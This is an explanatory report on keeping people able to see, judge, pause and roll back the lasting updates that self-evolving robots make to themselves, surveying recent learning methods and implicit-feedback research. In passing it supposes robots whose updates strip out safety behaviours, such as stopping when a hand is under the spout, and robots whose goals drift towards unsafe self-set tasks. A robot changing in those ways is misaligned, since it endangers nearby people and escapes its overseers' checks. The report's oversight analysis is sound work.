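# Human oversight of robots and other embodied agents that change their own behaviour from feedback

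## What is a self-evolving embodied agent, and what does overseeing one mean?

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, usually a robot. Examples include warehouse arms that sort parcels, self-driving cars and drones. Unlike a chatbot, an embodied agent works in a closed physical loop, in which its movements change the world and the resulting sensor readings shape its next movement. *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (Feng, Wang and Zhu, 2026) makes this coupling of perception, cognition and action central to its definition of the term.

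A self-evolving embodied agent, such as a robot, uses its own experience after deployment to make lasting changes to itself, at least partly on its own initiative. Most robots instead run software that engineers train and then freeze before deployment. That software gradually becomes less suited to its job as people move the furniture, ask for new things and wear out the robot's joints. A self-evolving agent is meant to adapt to such changes. Overseeing one means keeping people able to check the changes it makes to itself and refuse them where necessary.

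A self-evolving robot most often changes its policy, the learned rule that turns what it senses into what it does. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) write a policy as a function π(·|o), which assigns a probability to each action the agent might take next, given an observation o. For a robot reaching towards a cup, o might be a camera image plus the current joint angles, and an action might be a small movement of the arm.

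Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large neural networks that take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output robot movements. Developers start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, which helps the robot handle a mug with an unfamiliar shape.

Developers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, the network learns to copy demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions and receives a score for the outcome. A training algorithm then makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely. Nobody has to show the robot the right movement, but someone or something has to supply the score, and training will favour whatever the score measures.

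### Which changes count as self-evolution

In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) apply three tests they adapted from Gao and colleagues' survey of software agents. An update must pass all three.

- It must be driven by experience: it comes from the robot's own record of what it sensed and did, from data it generated itself or from human feedback, and it addresses a specific shortcoming.
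- It must be persistent, so that the robot behaves differently from then on and not only for the task in hand.
- It must be autonomous, in that the robot has some mechanism for starting exploration, reflection or reconfiguration itself, even if it also learns from data that people collected beforehand.

A self-evolving embodied agent learns from its own experience, retains what it learns, and starts the learning itself. A household robot that makes tea fails the first condition if it improves only through software its manufacturer trained in a laboratory. It fails the second if it steers around a misplaced chair but keeps no trace of having done so, and the third if it retrains only when a technician loads a data set and presses start.

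That last case is not entirely clear-cut. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish active self-evolution, which the robot initiates, from passive self-evolution, which is triggered by outside data and control. A purely passive system seems to fail the autonomy test, yet they mark 18 of the 32 entries in their table of representative methods as passive. Gao and colleagues openly relax the same requirement. They call full autonomy an aspiration and include early forms, which they label "proto-evolution", to avoid excluding most of the existing work.

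*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard. Its scale places any system whose lasting changes depend on people labelling data or stepping in during improvement at level zero, however much the system learns. This is a sensible rule for measuring how well robots improve without help. For oversight, a looser definition that includes these systems is more practical, because a robot whose behaviour has changed presents its owner with much the same problem whether the robot or a person's correction started the change.

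### Five parts and two loops

Nguyen and colleagues describe a deployed robot as five parts, any of which an update may change. The tea-making robot, which Feng and colleagues also use as an example, can illustrate each part.

| Part | What it holds | A lasting change in the tea robot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (π) | The rule from sensing to movement | It grips thin porcelain more gently after cracking a cup |
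| Perception (Φ) | The networks that turn raw sensor data into objects and positions | It detects a glass kettle that it used to miss |
| Memory (M) | Stored experience, a library of skills, and a world model (a learned simulator that predicts what will happen if the robot acts in a certain way) | It records that the cups now live in the cabinet by the window |
| Workflow (W) | The way it splits a job into steps and orders them | It checks the water level before fetching the cup |
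| Body (B) | The body model, its internal description of its own shape, joints and sensors | It revises its estimate of a wrist joint that has worn loose |

The body row has no counterpart in a software agent, because code does not wear out with use. The parts also depend on one another. For example, a new camera changes perception, so the policy receives different inputs from those it learned on, even though nobody has changed the policy.

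In symbols, the robot at step n of its development is sₙ = (π, Φ, M, W, B), and its next version is

sₙ₊₁ = E(sₙ, eₙ, θₙ).

Here eₙ is the experience the robot has gathered since deployment, E is the learning procedure that turns experience into updates, and θₙ is that procedure's settings. Nguyen and colleagues add a second equation, θₙ₊₁ = F(θₙ, eₙ), under which those settings also change, but more slowly. The robot may therefore change how it learns to pour as well as how it pours, so an overseer who understood its learning procedure a year ago could be wrong about how it learns now.

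The robot runs two loops at different speeds. In the fast loop, which takes milliseconds to seconds, the five parts stay fixed and the robot acts. In the slow loop, which takes hours to months, accumulated experience produces a candidate update, which the robot may or may not adopt. Self-evolution happens only in the slow loop. The loops are less separate in practice, since some methods listed in the same survey update online, while the robot is still interacting with its surroundings.

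What the slow loop ought to achieve is, in their formulation, to maximise the expected value of

Σₙ γⁿ (Uₙ − ρ₁D − ρ₂R), with every sₙ inside a safe set.

Uₙ is the useful work the robot does between two updates, and γ sets how much later periods count. D is a penalty for changing faster than anyone can verify the changes, R is a penalty for losing abilities the robot already had, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ set the weights of these penalties. A tea robot that learns to make coffee in a day but forgets how to switch off the kettle scores well on U and badly on R. The formula is an ideal, and Nguyen and colleagues concede that the total is hard to measure. It still shows that changing quickly can itself be a drawback, even when every change looks like an improvement.

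### How much of this exists

Feng and colleagues instead distinguish adaptive from self-evolving intelligence. Adaptive intelligence adjusts behaviour within a given system, typically by changing a model's parameters. Self-evolving intelligence changes the system that produces the behaviour: how it organises memory, which tasks it sets itself, how it models the world and its own body, its network architecture, and even its hardware.

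The two accounts disagree about a common case. Suppose the tea robot retrains its policy overnight on the day's spills, keeping the same network and goals. This is self-evolution by the three tests, provided the robot started the process, but adaptation by the table in which Feng and colleagues compare the two kinds of intelligence. Their definition also covers the robot's power to choose or invent its own tasks, which the five-part description leaves mostly implicit. They consider this power harder to engineer than memory updating, because goals may drift and the robot may generate unsafe tasks.

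Feng and colleagues state that no existing system achieves the full loop their definition requires, in which all the software components and the hardware evolve together. They describe existing studies as partial realisations, and their own paper as a vision, not a review of a mature technology. Zhou and colleagues find no demonstration, in the literature they survey, of a robot that has improved its own way of improving and so learned better in later rounds.

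The label is nevertheless widely used. *Zetta ζ* (2026) presents what it calls the first realised self-evolving embodied agent, which improves through changes to the code around its underlying policy, while the policy's parameters stay fixed. This is a lasting but narrow kind of change. When someone describes a robot as self-evolving, it makes sense to ask which of the five parts changes and who starts the change.

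### Feedback that people give, and feedback they give off

Some of the experience behind an update comes from task outcomes, such as whether the cup arrived full. The rest comes from people, in two forms.

Explicit feedback is a signal that a person gives on purpose to teach or correct the agent. The person might demonstrate a movement, say "less milk", or take hold of the robot's arm and guide it. The robot can also ask for a comparison, such as which of two ways of handing over a cup the user prefers. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, so the choice of question matters a good deal.

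Implicit feedback is a signal that the robot reads from people's behaviour or bodies and that they did not intend as instruction, such as a wince when the tea comes too close. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) uses brain responses that arise automatically when a person perceives an error, recorded through electrodes on the scalp. With implicit feedback, nobody has to interrupt the task to comment on it. The drawback for oversight is that a person can shape a robot's future behaviour without deciding to, and perhaps without knowing.

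Deliberate signals can also mislead a robot. Someone who hits the emergency stop while the robot is pouring, because a child has run into the kitchen, is telling it to stop, not judging how it pours. Zhou and colleagues advise keeping emergency stops distinguishable from demonstrations of successful behaviour.

### The four powers of an overseer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a broad working definition of human oversight of AI: a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary, to sufficiently reduce the risks of using it. Overseeing an agent that changes itself means having four powers over each update.

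The overseer has to know when the robot has changed. If the tea robot pours differently one day, its owner cannot tell by watching whether it learned something overnight or was given a different cup, so she needs a record. Feng and colleagues propose logging every software and hardware change, but Nguyen and colleagues report that there is still no agreed way to audit such a change afterwards. They add that audits are easier when the change is outside the network's weights, for instance in a scoring rule written as code, which a person can read line by line.

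Seeing a change is of little use unless the overseer can also judge it, which takes more than checking that the robot has improved at the task it practised. An update can raise overall performance while removing a rarely used behaviour that matters for safety. For example, a robot that has learned to pour faster may no longer stop when a hand comes under the spout. If the overseer checks only the pouring, nobody will find out until someone puts a hand there.

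An emergency stop button stops a robot's arm, but it does not necessarily stop the learning process, which may later install the same update again. The limits that Nguyen and colleagues want people to keep on the whole process therefore include the ability to pause the agent's evolution.

The remaining power is rollback, which reverses an update by returning the agent to an earlier version of its software. Someone must have kept that version and a way to restore it. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) notes that two systems that retrain policies from real-robot trials report no rollback path. Rollback also restores only software. As Zhou and colleagues observe, restoring an old policy cannot undo a mechanical fault or a change in friction. It also cannot mend the cup. The old version may be the wrong one to return to if it was tuned to a wrist that has since worn or a gripper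 that someone has replaced.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four more general conditions for an effective overseer: causal power over the system, epistemic access (knowing what to do and when), self-control, and fitting intentions. The powers to see and judge fall under epistemic access, and the powers to stop and reverse fall under causal power. Self-control and fitting intentions concern the person, who must be able to act and must want to reduce the risk.

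One person may not hold all four powers. An owner, for example, may have only the red button. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so, and so create an illusion of control.

### Approving an action and approving an update

Most thinking about human control of machines concerns the machines' actions. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a driver who halts an automatic parking manoeuvre while small children walk past, then lets it resume. Such an intervention is temporary by definition and leaves the system unchanged. Herrmann calls a lasting change to the system reconfiguration. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight,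 which may involve retraining or redesigning the system.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that for self-evolving robots, the unit of approval becomes the update instead of the individual action. An action happens once, in a situation the overseer can look at, but an update governs every later action of the part it changes, including in situations that have not arisen yet. The overseer is therefore approving a tendency to behave in certain ways after seeing only a sample of that behaviour.

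The sample may need to be large. Suppose an update raises the chance of a scalding spill from one pour in a thousand to one in two hundred. An owner who watches ten pours has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing no spill. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, she would have to watch about 600 pours, which would take four months at five cups of tea a day. By then the robot may have updated itself again, so her observations would be of an earlier version.

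Overseers have time to review an update, which can usually wait an hour or a week for testing, but not a motor command that takes effect in milliseconds. In *ETA* (2026), a design for robot agents, the model may propose an update but cannot rewrite its tools, controllers or safety rules. The surrounding software uses the delay to test each proposal before it can affect later behaviour. Zhou and colleagues split approval into two decisions, and an update can merit one without the other. Accepting an update means that later versions will build on it, while releasing it means allowing it to drive a physical robot under stated conditions.

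Approval of updates also matters more as people stop watching a robot's actions. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes six levels of robot autonomy. At the level where a robot can do one fixed task, a person watches it constantly. At the next level, where robots follow spoken instructions through several steps, the person only has to step in on request. The survey finds no evidence of sustained, unattended operation across a broad domain at the level above that, but developers are aiming for it, and nobody would be present to catch a bad movement.

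In a robot that learns, though, the two kinds of approval can overlap. Herrmann's driver can stop the car knowing that it will park the same way tomorrow. If the car instead stores her intervention and trains on it, she has also contributed to an update, even if she didn't mean to and no one reviews it.

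## How do robots change their own behaviour after deployment?

Some robots already store people's interventions and train on them. This training changes the weights of the policy, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the network turns a camera image into a movement. A robot can also keep its weights fixed and change its memory, so that the same network moves the arm differently because it draws on different past events. It can also add a skill to its library or edit an existing one. These methods differ in how much work they leave to people and how easily people can undo the changes.

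### Retraining the weights in batches

In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence published RECAP, a method for retraining a VLA on its own attempts at a task. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (*π*0.6*, 2025) used it on two-armed robots that make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. They started with a VLA that had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, gave it more demonstrations of the specific task, then repeated a four-step cycle.

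1. **Collect attempts.** The robot tries the task hundreds of times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts an expert watches and takes over by remote control when the robot goes wrong. The data set keeps both the robot's movements and the expert's.
2. **Train a value model.** This second neural network takes the camera images and the instruction and estimates how far the robot is from finishing. Every time step costs one point and a failed attempt costs a large penalty, so the value V(o) of a moment is roughly minus the number of steps left, and much lower if failure is likely.
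3. **Label each movement by its advantage**, which measures whether things went better or worse than the value model expected.
4. **Retrain the policy** on all the data, including the bad movements, with each movement's label attached as a short text.

The advantage compares the value model's estimates before and after a stretch of n steps:

A(oₜ, aₜ) = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ),

where each r is the score for one step. Suppose the value model puts the tea robot 500 steps from serving the cup, and 50 steps later puts it 400 steps away. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50, and the advantage is −50 − 400 + 500 = 50. If it had fumbled the lid and the estimate had gone up to 520, the advantage would have been −50 − 520 + 500 = −70.

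Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, rebuilt RECAP to compare it with a method of their own, and they write its labelling rule as one formula. In plain notation, a movement gets the label

I = 1 (good) if A > ε or c = 1, and I = 0 (bad) otherwise.

Here ε is the advantage threshold, and c is 1 if the movement came from a human correction. In their version, Wang and colleagues set ε so that 30 per cent of the recorded movements met it.

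A human correction therefore skips the test, and the training treats the expert's movement as one to copy even if the value model estimates that it made things worse. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable on the assumption that experts always give good corrections. But they concede in the same paper that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality, partly because taking over in the middle of a task is disruptive. The rule gives whoever holds the controls direct influence over the robot's later behaviour, even when their corrections are clumsy.

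During training, the policy learns which movements go with the text label "Advantage: positive" and which go with the negative version. When the robot goes back to work, the software always supplies the positive label, so the policy produces the kind of movement that received that label in training.

For each new round, the engineers retrain from the original pre-trained model rather than the previous round's policy, because they found this helped avoid drift. This also helps oversight, because a fault in one round's weights does not pass directly into the next. Faults in the data can still carry over, since the data set keeps growing.

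On the diverse laundry and espresso tasks, the robots' own practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. For folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each, with no corrections, raised successes per hour by 50 per cent. For box assembly, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with an expert ready to intervene. Successes per hour fell after the first round but reached twice the starting rate after the second, so judging the method on the first round alone would have been misleading.

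RECAP can also remove a specific habit. The starting policy often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, which Amin and colleagues had defined as a failure. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train out a dangerous movement. But the method works on whatever people mark as failure, so it could also train out a useful precaution that makes the robot miss its time limit.

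### Retraining while the robots work

RECAP's engineers collect a batch of attempts, retrain, and send the robots out again. Learning While Deploying, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, collects attempts and retrains while the robots keep working. The team, most of whom work for the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks. Four were grocery jobs, such as restocking a freezer and putting misplaced items back. The other four were brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, which each take three to five minutes.

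Every robot uploads recordings of its finished attempts to a shared store. A central computer keeps training one policy on the pooled recordings, and the robots receive new versions while they continue working. Engineers don't have to start each update. People still decide whether an attempt succeeded, and an operator takes over when a robot needs correcting.

The learning rule differs from RECAP's. Instead of sorting past movements into good and bad, it trains a critic, a network Q(s, a) that estimates how well things will turn out if the robot makes movement a in situation s. Training then pushes the policy towards

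π*(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ),

where π₀ is the policy that learned by imitation, before any reinforcement learning, and λ sets how much the critic's scores count. A movement that π₀ would almost never make stays rare unless the critic scores it very highly. This keeps the new policy near the old one, but how near depends on λ and on the critic being right.

These robots also handle human corrections differently from RECAP robots. Corrections go into the store as ordinary recordings and take the score of the attempt they belong to. If an operator steps in and the attempt still fails, her movements count as part of a failure. The same intervention can therefore teach the two kinds of robot different things, and the operator may not know which kind she is controlling.

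Each method in the comparison had four hours on the fleet, or about 60 robot-hours. Learning While Deploying then reached an average score of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the imitation-trained policy. The team's version of RECAP and a method that learns by imitating human corrections both scored 0.85.

Most of the rise from 0.76 to 0.95 came from stored data. Before the robots started, Wang and colleagues had applied the same learning rule to 652.5 hours of earlier recordings, including about 337 hours of demonstrations and 188 hours in which people deliberately explored ways of failing. That stage raised the score to 0.88, and the four hours of learning after deployment added the other 0.07.

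The abstract describes the 0.95 as a success rate, but this is accurate only for the grocery tasks, where each attempt either succeeds or fails. For the long tasks, trained evaluators scored each step as 1, 0.5 or 0 and averaged the scores. A robot that gets seven of eight steps right and then drops the cup scores 0.875, even though it failed to serve the tea.

Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that their framework "does not explicitly model execution safety". The reward is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise, so a robot that scrapes the freezer door on its way to success earns the same reward as a careful one. The robot can learn caution only from the demonstrations, from operators stepping in, or from careless movements that also make the task fail.

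### Doing without expert corrections

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, October 2026), by a team from Tsinghua University, AgiBot and the company Infinigence AI, describes a way to keep improving a robot policy without experts driving the robots by remote control. Such experts are expensive, and a fleet ten times the size would need many more of them. The team trained shared policies on up to 96 robots, and nobody demonstrated or corrected anything once the main learning stage had begun.

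The policy learns only from movements in successful attempts. Failures determine which of those movements it practises most. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end. It then searches the fleet's successful attempts for moments when the scene looked similar and the arms were in similar positions. The ten closest matches, with a second or so on either side, get a higher priority in training:

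new priority = ρ × old priority + share of the movement that falls inside a match.

If one robot keeps jamming a charger into its slot at an angle, the search finds recordings of other robots putting it in straight, and the policy gets extra practice on those. Each match loses about half its influence after five or six further searches, with the decay factor ρ set at 0.88. The method uses no value model or critic. When Yu and colleagues switched off the search and sampled successes evenly, the success rate on a 16-robot test fell from 86.7 to 64.2 per cent.

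The 96 robots practised packing a phone, its charger and other accessories into a box. The success rate rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, measured over 120 attempts on two robots of the same model that had contributed no training data. People controlling the robots remotely succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts.

With smaller fleets of eight robots, the policies for phone packaging and stool assembly ended up worse than they had started, possibly because so few robots did not produce enough successes to match the range of failures. This happened even though Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a small enough update of this kind raises the success rate. One assumption is that the search favours the stages where the robot fails most.

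The robots also learned from experts. Before the main stage, each policy had learned from demonstrations and then from operators' corrections across a fleet. Those corrections raised the average success rate across the study's five tasks from 36.3 to 81.0 per cent, and the robots' own experience then raised it to 97.3 per cent.

People also stayed busy during the main stage. The 96-robot run lasted from mid-morning to early evening, and the fleet completed 9,834 attempts, or about 24 a minute outside the lunch break. Operators no longer had to be skilled drivers, but they had to be present to judge the outcomes, put the phones and boxes back, and watch for danger.

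### Effects beyond the practised task

All these results concern tasks that the robots had practised. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained general-purpose policies on growing numbers of tasks in MolmoSpaces, a benchmark of simulated scenes, and then tested them on tasks left out of the training. When the practice tasks were varied enough, methods that learned a critic also improved performance on the unseen tasks, and they avoided the forgetting that retraining can cause. The gains from imitating the robot's own successes transferred much less well to unseen tasks.

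This helps robot makers, who cannot train a robot on every job in advance. It also gives overseers another reason to test an update on more tasks than the ones that prompted it.

One of the methods that Korniak and colleagues compare changes a robot's behaviour without changing its policy's weights. The policy proposes several movements, a critic ranks them, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. The critic keeps learning, so the robot's choices change over time, but an inspector who compared policy files from different days would find no difference.

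### Keeping the weights and changing the memory

A robot can also adapt with no retraining at all. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VLRLA*, add a memory module to an existing VLA and then freeze every weight. At each step the network computes

(Mₜ, aₜ) = π(oₜ, ℓ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, dₜ₋₁ | Mₜ₋₁).

The robot uses a fixed rule to choose its next movement and update its memory. The rule takes as input the current observation, the instruction, the previous movement and its reward, a marker for the end of an attempt, and the old memory. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning because the robot improves by trial and error but stores what it learns in its context, the record of recent events that its network takes as input.

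In one experiment, a robot arm faced a green plate and a yellow plate, with the instruction to put a power adapter "into the plate". Only one colour earned a reward, and nobody told the robot which. After it picked a plate, the result went into its memory as a 1 or a 0, and this single number triggered the change in its behaviour. Over 44 runs, the success rate climbed steadily after the first attempt, once the robot had a reward in memory.

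The network has to learn beforehand how to use such a memory. Shi and colleagues train it on histories in which performance improves over time. For a fruit-placing task, they made these histories by hand. The robot first worked alone, then an operator corrected the first third of each attempt, then two thirds, and finally all of it. The network learned from 60 such attempts, and the underlying VLA had already been trained on about 80 ordinary demonstrations. Most of the human work therefore comes before deployment. Afterwards the robot needs no corrections, but it still needs a reward for each attempt.

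The evidence from real robots is modest. In the fruit task, the arm succeeded in 19 of 45 first attempts and 28 of 45 fourth attempts, compared with 21 for the original VLA. With so few runs, chance could account for part of the gain. The evidence from simulation is stronger. The average success rate across 12 tasks, six of them not used in training, rose from 50.9 to 63.4 per cent. A standard reinforcement learning method that did change the weights reached 60.0 per cent.

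Whether this counts as self-evolution depends on how long the memory lasts. In these experiments it covers only a handful of attempts at one task, which is not persistent enough to meet Nguyen and colleagues' requirement. But a developer could save it. In another simulation, Shi and colleagues loaded the memory from one run into a new run of the same task with a different starting layout, and on one task the initial success rate rose from about 0.55 to 0.7. Copying a useful memory to a second robot could presumably help that robot too, but a bad memory could also spread this way.

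Undoing a change here is simple in principle, because wiping the memory leaves the original network untouched. Reading the change is harder, because the memory is stored as internal network values. An owner who opened the file would not find a written statement that the robot now prefers the yellow plate.

### Adding and editing skills

A skill is a routine that the robot's planner can call by name, such as "open the tin" or "rinse the pot". Suppose the tea robot meets a tin with a screw lid, and its only routine pulls lids straight up. After failing, or when its owner asks, the robot drafts a new routine, either as program code or as a small network that it trains by practice. It tries the routine and, if the lid comes off, stores the routine under a name with a note of when to use it. The planner can then choose it. The owner may only make the request and judge the result, though she could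 also demonstrate the movement or ask to see the code first. The agent in *Zetta ζ* does something similar when it changes the code around a fixed policy.

A new skill is separate from the existing ones, so removing it from the library should restore the earlier behaviour. An edit to an existing skill, however, changes every task that uses it. If the robot raises its pouring height because the new teapot is taller, it will also pour from higher up when it fills a shallow cup with boiling water.

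The added part can also be a learned network that works alongside a fixed policy. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg et al., 2026) adapts a VLA to a task with a small set of demonstrations and then freezes it. A much smaller network learns to refine the movement that the VLA proposes, using that proposal and a compressed summary of what the VLA has computed. Training penalises large departures from the proposal.

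The new network learns fast because it is small. Real robots improved at four high-precision tasks, such as plugging in an Ethernet cable, within minutes to a few hours of practice. The success rate on a difficult screw-insertion task rose from 20 to 65 per cent. This is reinforcement learning of weights, but it has the main advantage of a separate skill, because removing the small network leaves the frozen VLA unchanged. A person still marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and operators can step in.

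### What people still have to do

The methods that ran on real robots compare as follows.

| Method | What changes | What sets off a change | What people did while the robot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP (Amin and colleagues) | The whole policy | Engineers retrain after a batch of attempts | Judged outcomes, reset the scene, corrected some attempts |
| Learning While Deploying (Wang and colleagues) | The part of the policy that generates movements | Attempts arrive from the fleet and training runs continuously | Judged outcomes, corrected when needed |
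| Fleet experience (Yu and colleagues) | The policy | Attempts arrive from the fleet, and failures steer the practice | Judged outcomes, reset the scene, watched for danger |
| RL Token (Xu and colleagues) | A small network beside a frozen VLA | Training runs during a practice session | Judged outcomes, could correct |
| VLRLA (Shi and colleagues) | Memory only | Each new movement and reward | No corrections, but each attempt needed a reward |

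Methods that learn from the robots' own successes or from memory depend less on skilled drivers, but they still need a verdict. All four methods that retrain a network would therefore sit at level zero on the strict scale of Zhou and colleagues. This has an advantage for oversight, because a person has some say in every attempt the robot learns from.

People have little influence over what the robot learns. If someone presses the stop button because the robot swung a kettle past a child's head, the training may still reward the attempt unless that person also marks it as a failure.

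None of these studies reports robots learning from customers in ordinary use. RECAP comes closest. Its trained policies made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and assembled boxes that a factory used for real packaging. But the attempts they learned from were trials that staff ran and labelled. The 96 robots worked at a single site with operators on hand. In these papers, "deployment" mostly means a company's own staff running robots on set tasks.

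At home, though, few owners will judge every cup of tea, or put the tin back on the shelf so that the robot can try again. The robot could instead estimate its own success. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fleet practised this way, using a model's predictions of how many steps remained. This would remove most of the remaining labour, but also the one point at which, in nearly all of these systems, a person decides what the robot learns from.

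## What can a robot learn from people's unintended reactions?

An owner who never rates the tea her robot serves may still wince when the robot spills it. If the robot could treat the wince as negative feedback, it could keep learning without asking her to do anything. Several research groups have built systems that try to do this using facial expressions or brain activity. Systems that use brain activity could also let people who cannot easily speak or move influence how a robot behaves.

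### From a wince to a new policy

A sensor, such as a camera pointed at the face, records the person's reaction. A decoder, usually a small neural network, estimates from the recording how well the robot just did. A learning algorithm then treats the estimate as a reward and makes the movements that came before a bad reaction less likely.

The brain responses in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* are called error-related potentials. They typically appear within half a second of the person noticing a mistake, in recordings of the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The decoder outputs p, the probability that a recording contains such a response, and the robot's reward for that moment is

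r = 1 − p.

Suppose the tea robot swings the kettle over its owner's laptop and the decoder estimates p at 0.8. The robot then gets a reward of 0.2. When it goes round the laptop and p is 0.1, the reward is 0.9, so over many trips training favours the detour. The study adds this reward to the usual rewards for finishing the task and avoiding collisions.

The decoder must itself learn from examples, so researchers need to know which of the robot's actions were bad before they can train it to read facial expressions or brain signals. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had people watch a simulated taxi that gained six points for picking up a passenger, lost one for hitting a roadblock and lost five for hitting a parked car. The viewers were paid according to the taxi's score, so the researchers could assume that they would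 dislike a crash. A network then learned to predict from the viewers' facial and head movements which of the three events had just happened.

### Experiments with faces and brain signals

In a live test of the face decoder, ten new people watched a taxi that adjusted its driving to their expressions. The taxi beat a random policy in nine of the ten sessions. Cui and colleagues also showed people a real robot arm sorting rubbish, and the decoder ranked eight of the arm's movements from best to worst in roughly the right order. But the arm followed fixed movements and did not learn from the faces.

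*Human-agent co-adaptation using error-related potentials* (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018) cites earlier experiments in which physical robots learned from brain signals to reach for targets, sort objects and recognise gestures. In the paper's own experiment, a humanoid robot secretly chose one of three objects and looked back and forth between the objects and a person, who had to guess its choice. When the robot revealed the answer, software checked the person's EEG for signs of a wrong guess and made the robot's preceding pattern of glances more or less likely depending on the result. The robot began each run of 50 rounds looking around at random, so people at first guessed right about a third of the time. By the end of the runs, the median person was right 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

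The 2025 study set a harder task but used a simulated arm instead of a real robot. The arm had to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. During the simulation, the software replayed EEG from people who had watched a robot in an older experiment, so nobody was reacting to this arm. Late in training it succeeded in 39 per cent of tests, compared with 54 per cent for an arm trained on a detailed reward that engineers had designed by hand. An arm rewarded only for success and penalised for collisions never succeeded. The result shows that a learning algorithm can cope with a signal this noisy, but not that people's brain activity reveals how they want an arm to move around obstacles.

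In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) used infrared light to measure blood flow at the front of the brain in 25 people while they watched or controlled a simulated robot and two video games. Their decoders scored 67 per cent on average at telling good actions from bad, and 46 per cent when they also had to separate mediocre actions from terrible ones. These are F1 scores, which fall when a decoder misses cases or raises false alarms.

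In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) then used such recordings to train a simulated arm. Adding the brain signal to the reward made little or no difference. Adding it to the algorithm's running estimates of each action's value helped, but only early in training. The gains shrank when the researchers scrambled some of the decoder's output, which suggests that the gains came from the brain signal.

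| Study | Signal | People | Decoder performance | What learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Face and head movements | 17 for training, 10 new people in the live test | Better than chance at ranking the three events | Simulated taxi |
| Ehrlich and Cheng | EEG | 13, after excluding 3 whom the decoder could not read | 82 per cent correct | Real humanoid robot |
| *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* | EEG, replayed | 12 | Mostly 70 to 90 per cent correct | Simulated arm |
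| Santaniello and colleagues | Blood flow, replayed | 21 | F1 of 67 to 72 per cent for good or bad | Simulated arm |

Decoders also transfer poorly from one person to another. In the 2025 blood-flow study, adding a small sample of a new person's data raised the score for telling good from bad by 17 per cent. The models in *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) worked across varied interactions by the same person, but the researchers did not test them on people whose data they had not been trained on. A household robot would probably need a calibration session with each family member, and would still misread guests' reactions.

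### Why most error signals can be wrong

Most of a decoder's error signals can be false even if it is right nine times out of ten, when the robot rarely makes errors. Suppose 5 per cent of the robot's actions are errors, and the decoder catches 91 per cent of them and correctly clears 91 per cent of the good actions. Out of 1,000 pours, 50 go wrong, and the decoder flags about 45 of those. It also flags 9 per cent of the 950 good pours, which is about 86. Only about 45 of its 131 error signals, or 35 per cent, are right.

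The decoder's silence is much more trustworthy. Of the 869 pours it clears, fewer than five were errors.

This problem gets worse as the robot improves. In the first run of Ehrlich and Cheng's guessing game, the decoder detected about 75 per cent of wrong guesses and mistakenly flagged about 14 per cent of right ones. At those rates, about 92 per cent of its error signals would have been correct at the start, when two thirds of guesses were wrong, but only about 38 per cent by the end, when about one guess in ten was wrong. A robot that keeps learning from such a decoder after it has become competent is therefore learning mostly from false alarms.

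Averaging can rescue the signal if the decoder's mistakes are random. If a way of pouring goes wrong with probability q, the decoder flags it with probability

f = 0.09 + 0.82q.

Gentle pours go wrong 5 per cent of the time, but the decoder flags 13 per cent of them. Hasty pours go wrong 15 per cent of the time, and the decoder flags 21 per cent of them. The hasty pour still looks worse, so a robot that compares averages will learn to prefer the gentle one, but it will need more pours to do so. It would take about 170 pours of each kind for the gap to reach twice its standard error, compared with about 70 if the decoder were perfect.

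Learning algorithms can also allow for random mistakes. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, warn that wrongly decoded labels can destabilise training, so they treated each label as uncertain evidence about which moves the person would prefer. In simple computer games, with five people watching, this made training about twice as fast.

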